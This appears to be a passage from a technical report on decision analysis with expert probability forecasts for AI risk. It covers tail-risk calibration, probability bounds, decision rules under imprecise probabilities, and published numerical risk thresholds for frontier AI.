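Much of the evidence that some people are good at assigning probabilities comes from forecasting tournaments, but researchers disagree about whether it applies to tail probabilities. In 2022, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, and two co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". They accused it of using sports-like contests to estimate tail risks that require the mathematics of extreme values.

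Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that this was never the aim. The US intelligence community sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon. The organisers chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. One question was whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013. Over four years and more than 400 questions, superforecasters' Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of various competitors.

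A forecaster's record on events between 10% and 90% can't establish that their 1% estimates are right. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they add that nobody knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. For tail questions, they suggest asking for full distributions and using a logarithmic score, which severely penalises a forecaster for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% when the event happens.

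They also argue that the critics can't avoid probabilities. Preparing for every imaginable catastrophe would cost too much, so someone has to decide which ones deserve precautions, and that decision depends on how likely they seem. If governments refused to judge likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology. They ask what a prudent US president would have done after learning in autumn 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

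#### The probability of an event and the size of its loss

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answer that the chance of a loss above some threshold *K* is a different quantity from the expected loss above it. If *X* is the loss, the two are related by

expected loss from outcomes above *K* = *K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards

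The first term counts every event above the threshold as only as bad as an event at the threshold. The integral adds the harm beyond that point and can be far larger than the first term.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI-related disaster kills more than a million people, and that the chance of exceeding larger tolls falls as a power of the toll. The first million deaths in such a disaster contribute 10,000 expected deaths. If the power is 3, doubling the toll divides the chance by eight, and deaths beyond the first million add 5,000 expected deaths. If the power is 1.1, they add 100,000. The second forecast has more than seven times the expected deaths of the first, although both give the same 1% chance of more than a million deaths.

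Taleb and colleagues put the power for wars and pandemics well below 1. The integral is then infinite unless something caps the loss, as the size of the population does. They also show that a small error in a probability can become a huge error in the matching loss, which is the loss that has that probability of being exceeded. Halving the probability raises the matching loss by 26% if the power is 3, but quadruples it if the power is 0.5.

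Being good at predicting the probability provides some information about the expected loss, although they conclude that it provides none. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of more than a million deaths implies between 10,000 and 80 million expected deaths from such events. That range is much too wide for choosing the size of a safeguard, but raising the probability from 1% to 10% would raise both ends of it tenfold.

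The objection about size matters little when the office asks whether AI will arrive within 5 years, because the answer is yes or no. It also matters less for human extinction, where the number of deaths is by definition close to the whole population. The lack of evidence about calibration at 1% is still a problem for both questions.

For harms that vary in size, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, one threshold isn't enough. The office could ask each expert for the chance of losses above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and for the largest loss the expert thinks possible. The chance of exceeding a loss can't rise as the loss gets larger, so these answers put upper and lower limits on the integral of that chance between each pair of thresholds. Suppose an expert gives 10%, 2% and 0.5%, and a maximum of $1 trillion. The expected loss from attacks above $1 billion is then between about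 $0.7 billion and $7.3 billion. Most of that range comes from the 0.5% chance of a loss above $100 billion.

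## Deciding whether the bound is tight enough to act on

The pooled forecast of A and B bounds the chance of AI arriving within 5 years between 0% and 36%, and the office's fitted curves give estimates from 0.4% to 9.1%. Whether these ranges are narrow enough to act on depends on what the office would do at each probability within them.

### The decision threshold

Suppose the safeguard costs 5 units (millions of dollars, say), and arrival within 5 years would cause 100 units of harm that the safeguard would have prevented. If the office starts now, it pays 5 whatever happens. If it waits, it loses 100 with probability *p*, which is 100*p* on average. Starting is cheaper on average when 100*p* is more than 5, so

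decision threshold = cost of the precaution / avoidable loss = 5/100 = 5%

Only harm that the safeguard would prevent counts as avoidable. If early arrival would cause 250 units of harm and the safeguard would prevent 40% of it, the avoidable loss is again 100. If it would prevent only 20%, the avoidable loss is 50 and the threshold rises to 10%.

If the office expects to build the safeguard eventually, starting now only brings the expense forward. At 4% interest, spending 5 units today instead of in five years costs about 0.89 units more, which lowers the threshold to 0.9%. The example uses the full cost of 5 units, which is right if a safeguard built now would be obsolete by the time of a later arrival.

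### Testing a range against the threshold

A range of probabilities settles the choice only if all of it lies on one side of the threshold.

| Method | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Choice at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cantelli's bound, pooled summaries | 0% to 36% | Undecided |
| Single peak, pooled summaries | 0% to 16% | Undecided |
| Cantelli's bound, A and B separately | 0% to 20% | Undecided |
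| Single peak, A and B separately | 0% to 8.9% | Undecided |
| Lognormal curve, pooled summaries | 0.4% | Wait |
| Gamma curve, pooled summaries | 2.9% | Wait |
| Weibull curve, pooled summaries | 5.05% | Start, but only just |
| Normal curve, pooled summaries | 9.1% | Start |

With the Weibull, starting saves an average of only 0.05 units, so the office loses almost nothing if it chooses wrongly. The loss from a wrong choice grows as the true chance gets further from the threshold. If the office waits, it is worse off by an average of 4.1 units if the true chance is 9.1%, and by 31 units if it is 36%.

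When the office fits A and B separately, all four curves give 2.3% or less, so the office should wait whichever curve it prefers. The choice of curve changes the decision only when the office starts from the pooled mean and standard deviation.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) suggests a similar test for experiments that measure how much an AI system helps people do something dangerous. A developer can check that the average effect is below the threshold or, more cautiously, that the upper end of its confidence interval is. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends running a larger experiment. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval, but surveying more experts like A and B would not narrow the range from 0% to 36%.

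### Choices that the bound does settle

The office can make some decisions without a curve. Suppose it is also considering an emergency programme that costs 40 units and would prevent the same loss of 100. The programme's threshold is 40%, which is above the 36% limit, so the office can reject it whatever shape the forecast has.

The bound can also justify spending. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that AI takes 75 years or more is at most 8.3%, so the chance that it arrives sooner is at least 91.7%. A safeguard that would last 75 years and prevent a loss of 100 units if AI arrived in that time would therefore be worth buying at any price up to about 91 units.

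### Why the bound can't certify a small early risk

To show that a tail probability is at most *p*, the office needs *s*²/(*s*² + *d*²) to be no more than *p*, where *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the distance from the mean to the deadline. Rearranging gives

*d*/*s* ≥ √(1/*p* − 1)

The table shows how many standard deviations the deadline must be from the mean.

| Probability to certify | Cantelli's bound | Single-peak bound | Normal curve |
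|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 21.1 | 3.1 |

In the pooled forecast, the five-year deadline is only 1.3 standard deviations before the mean. Choosing an earlier deadline helps less than one might expect, because no deadline can be earlier than today. The distance *d* is therefore never more than the mean, *m*, and the limit never falls below

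*s*²/(*s*² + *m*²) = *c*²/(1 + *c*²), where *c* = *s*/*m*

For the pool, *c* is 15/25, or 0.6, so the floor is about 26%, the same as the earlier limit for arrival today.

The office cannot certify 5% for any deadline unless *c* is about 0.23 or less. With a mean of 25 years, the standard deviation would have to be below 5.7 years, or below 4.6 years for a deadline five years away. Bounding the experts separately doesn't certify 5% either, because A's forecast has a *c* of 0.33 and a floor of 10%, and B's has a *c* of 0.43 and a floor of 16%.

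Many forecasts of AI are much wider than these. A forecast that gives AI the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, has a *c* of 1 and a floor of 50%. Lifland's forecast for automated coding also has a *c* of about 1 if the last 10% of its probability falls in 2100.

An office can therefore compute the floor first. If its threshold is below the floor, it needs a different kind of information, such as an early quantile, which has no such floor. In the earlier example, a 10% year 10 years away and a single later peak gave a limit of 5%. That equals the office's threshold, so waiting is never the worse choice.

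### When the range straddles the threshold

#### Planning for the worst case

One response is *maximin*, choosing the option with the best worst case. At worst, waiting has an average loss of 36 units, while starting has a certain loss of 5 units, so the office starts.

Maximin is common in operations research. Roos and colleagues describe a classic 1958 analysis by Scarf, in which a shop chooses how much stock to order but knows only the mean and variance of demand. Because the shop can order too much or too little, preparing for the worst demand leads to a compromise between the two. The office's choice has no such balance, because the cost of starting is certain. Under maximin, the office should therefore start whenever the top of the range is above 5%, whether the top is 6% or 36%.

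The rule also ignores the rest of the range, so it treats 0% to 36% the same as 30% to 36%, although starting is clearly right only in the second case. If the office faced ten unrelated dangers with the same range and costs, it would buy all ten safeguards, even if the true chance of each was close to zero.

Maximin can also make the office turn down a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga raised this kind of objection in 2010 in the study of *imprecise probability*, which represents a person's belief as a range of probabilities. He used two bets, which can be adapted to the office. The first pays 90 units if AI arrives within 5 years and costs 5 if it doesn't. The second costs 80 if AI arrives in that time and pays 10 if it doesn't. Taking both gains the office 10 if AI arrives and 5 if it doesn't. But if the bets are offered one at a time, a maximin office rejects both, because the first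 loses 5 on average if the chance of arrival is 0%, and the second loses 22.4 on average if the chance is 36%.

Elga was arguing against imprecise probabilities in general. A defender of maximin can reply that the office should judge the two bets together. This reply works if the office knows about the second bet when it decides on the first, but separate departments often make such decisions months apart.

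*Minimax regret* uses both ends of the range. The office works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice, then picks the one with the smaller maximum shortfall. For a range of 0% to 36%, waiting could fall short by 31 units and starting by 5, so the office starts. For a range of 0% to 8.9%, waiting could fall short by only 3.9 units and starting by 5, so the office waits, whereas under maximin it would start. In this problem, the office starts if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold, although the midpoint isn't an estimate of the true chance.

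A more permissive rule, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows every option that is best at some probability in the range. Waiting is best at 0% and starting is best at 36%, so the rule allows both. This accurately reflects what the evidence supports, but the office still has to choose between them.

#### Relying on a curve

The office can use a single curve if it has a reason for its shape, such as A's belief that AI needs nine more breakthroughs. It should then work out how much doubt about the curve would change the decision.

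Suppose the office accepts the pooled gamma's estimate of 2.9% but allows some probability that the curve is badly wrong and the true chance is 36%. If that probability is about 6%, the overall chance reaches 5%. Few people could be 94% sure that a forecast follows a gamma curve, so the 2.9% estimate isn't a strong reason to wait.

The case is stronger if the office has each expert's own summaries. The gamma curves fitted to each expert separately give 0.2%, and the worst case is 20%, so the doubt would have to exceed 24% before the office should start. Even with the normal curves, which give the highest of the four estimates, the doubt would have to exceed 15%.

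#### Asking one more question

The office could instead go back to the experts and ask, "Is the chance of arrival within 5 years above or below 1 in 20?" It can estimate what the answer is worth before asking.

Suppose it has only the pooled summaries and finds the four curves equally plausible.

1. Without asking, the average chance is (0.4% + 2.9% + 5.05% + 9.1%)/4, or about 4.4%. This is below the threshold, so the office waits and loses 4.4 units on average.
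2. If a reliable answer shows which side of 5% is right, the office waits under the lognormal and the gamma and starts under the other two. Its average loss is (0.4 + 2.9 + 5 + 5)/4, or about 3.3 units.
3. The difference, about 1.0 unit, is the most the office should pay for the answer.

If the safeguard costs $5 million, the answer is worth up to about $1 million, enough to pay for many careful interviews. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the normal curve's estimate of 9.1% is right. An answer that is wrong one time in five is worth about half as much.

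The value of the answer doesn't depend much on limiting the candidates to these four curves. Adding the two-humped forecast that gave a 30% chance of early arrival, with equal weight on all five, raises the average to 9.5%. Without an answer, the office would now start the safeguard. The answer is still worth about 1.3 units because it could show that the safeguard is unnecessary.

If A answers "above" and B answers "below", the office needs their actual numbers, because 8% and 1% average to less than 5% while 12% and 1% average to more. An answer just under 5% shouldn't reassure the office much, because A and B may understate small chances. If they do so by a factor of four, as the ice-sheet experts did, the office should start whenever their average is above 1.25%.

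#### Keeping the option open

Sometimes nobody can answer the question yet, but the office can delay its decision. Suppose designing the safeguard takes one year and costs 1 unit, building it costs another 4, and the office can stop after the design.

If the office expects to know by then which of the four curves is right, it can plan to build under the Weibull and the normal and stop under the others. Its average loss is then about 3.8 units, against 4.4 for waiting and 5 for committing to the whole project now. But if it learns nothing during the year, it will face the same 4.4% chance with only 4 units left to pay, so it will build and spend 5 in total, which is worse than waiting. Paying for the design phase makes sense only if the office can name something it expects to learn during it.

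### Numerical thresholds for AI risk

The office could derive its threshold from a cost and a loss, but people setting limits for AI developers rarely have agreed figures for either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes a society's *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk it will withstand, from a *risk threshold*, the level above which someone must act. It argues that a threshold needs a socially accepted trade-off between risk and benefit, and that efforts to govern AI have largely failed to discuss this trade-off.

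Other industries do have numerical risk thresholds. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that failures preventing an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes two ways to use a similar threshold for AI. A company could compare its estimated risk with the threshold directly, or use the threshold to decide which AI capabilities should trigger safety measures.

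#### What developers and regulators have set

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a system can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which can't be compared with an expert's probability.

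Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should estimate risk and decide in advance how much they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the estimate can be a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format. One of the Code's examples pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, but uses the placeholder "X–Y" for both instead of numbers. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for dangerous abilities that tests missed, later improvements to a system, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out.

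*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53 as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This gives a size of harm, but "plausibly" doesn't specify a probability, so an expert who gives such an event a 1% chance can't tell from it whether 1% is too high.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose a way to use a numerical risk tolerance if someone sets one. Developers would model the paths from an AI system to harm, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with the fixed tolerance before certifying the system for release. They deliberately leave the choice of tolerance to policymakers.

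#### Thresholds from economic models

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025; revised April 2026) calculates how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept for the benefits of AI. Without AI that can do every economically valuable task, consumption grows 1.75% a year. In one version of the model, building this AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability *p*, or raises growth to as much as 40% a year.

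If *W*₀ is total welfare without the AI and *W*₁ is total welfare with a safe one, the planner should build it only if (1 − *p*) × *W*₁ is greater than *W*₀. The highest tolerable risk is therefore

(*W*₁ − *W*₀)/*W*₁

This is again a cost divided by an avoidable loss. The precaution is not building the AI. Its cost is the welfare people would miss out on, and the avoidable loss is all the welfare they would otherwise have had.

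The answer depends heavily on *risk aversion*, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The table uses 30% growth and a 3% discount rate on future welfare. The last two columns compare the tolerable risk with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100, which were 0.12% for the median sceptic and 20% for the median concerned participant.

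| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk | Sceptics' 0.12% | Concerned group's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Below | Below |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | Below | Above |
| 2 | 0.001% | Above | Above |

The tolerable risk changes by a factor of about 39,000 between the first row and the last, while the two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of less than 200. With risk aversion of 1 or 2, the planner doesn't need to know which group is right. The groups' disagreement matters only in the middle row, Growiec and Prettner's preferred case. Growiec and Prettner advise caution about all these results, because it isn't clear that people's attitudes to consumption also determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The forecasts also cover a slightly different event, a catastrophe at any time up to 2100.

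The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in a set of slides (Jones 2025). He gives a tolerable one-time risk of 33% in the case that corresponds to the table's first row, and 2% or less with risk aversion of 2 or 3. But if AI would also halve death rates, the tolerable risk is about 25% even with risk aversion of 3, more than ten times what it is without that assumption.

Spending money to reduce the risk is justified at a much lower level of risk than giving up the technology. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which implies a loss of $10 million for a certain death. By the office's formula, spending $1,000 per person on a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile if the risk was above 0.1%, and even the sceptics' median is higher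 than that. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he models, without counting the welfare of future generations.

#### Whether expert estimates can test these thresholds

Estimates may be precise enough to act on when harms are frequent. Murray and colleagues want to use their models of cyberattacks to say, for example, that they are 90% confident annual damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI system scores above a certain level on a test. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't rise at all, analysts can see that the model was wrong. But Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and that it will get harder to know how much damage attackers would have done without AI.

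For a rare catastrophe, experts are more likely to be able to show that the risk is too high than that it is low enough. For example, if the office pools the 2023 forecasts, the pooled risk exceeds the 0.28% threshold when the concerned group gets more than 0.8% of the weight. To reject that conclusion, the office would have to be almost certain that the concerned group is wrong, and neither group has a record on such events that would justify that certainty.

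Showing that the risk is below 0.28% is much harder. An expert may be certain that the risk is zero if a safety argument holds, but unable to limit it if the argument fails. By the formula from software safety, that expert must be at least 99.72% confident in the argument. That is more than the 99.3% that Barrett and colleagues thought very hard to justify for a single component of a safety case.

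Coarser estimates have the same problem. Murray and colleagues describe another group's proposal to put likelihoods into bands that span orders of magnitude instead of asking for exact probabilities. Bands are easier to fill in honestly, but a band from 1% to 10% would include the office's 5% threshold, so the office would again have to ask a further question.

### A reporting template

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and they consider how to present AI risk estimates an unsolved problem. A short table can at least separate what the experts said from what the analyst added. It should list every curve the analyst tried, because a reader who sees only the pooled gamma's 2.9% would not know that a normal curve leads to the opposite decision. The office could report the following for A and B.

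| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The stated AI milestone is reached within 5 years |
| Experts' summaries | A: mean 15 years, standard deviation 5. B: mean 35 years, standard deviation 15. Equal weights |
| Range with no assumed shape | 0% to 20% |
| Range if each forecast has a single peak | 0% to 8.9% |
| Curves fitted to A and B separately | Lognormal 0.03%, gamma 0.2%, Weibull 1.2%, normal 2.3% |
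| If the summaries are wrong | The 20% limit becomes 50% if both standard deviations should be twice as large |
| Decision threshold | 5%, from a cost of 5 and an avoidable loss of 100 |
| Decision | Ask A and B for their chance of arrival within 5 years. If they can't give one, wait, unless the office has more than about 15% doubt about the curves |
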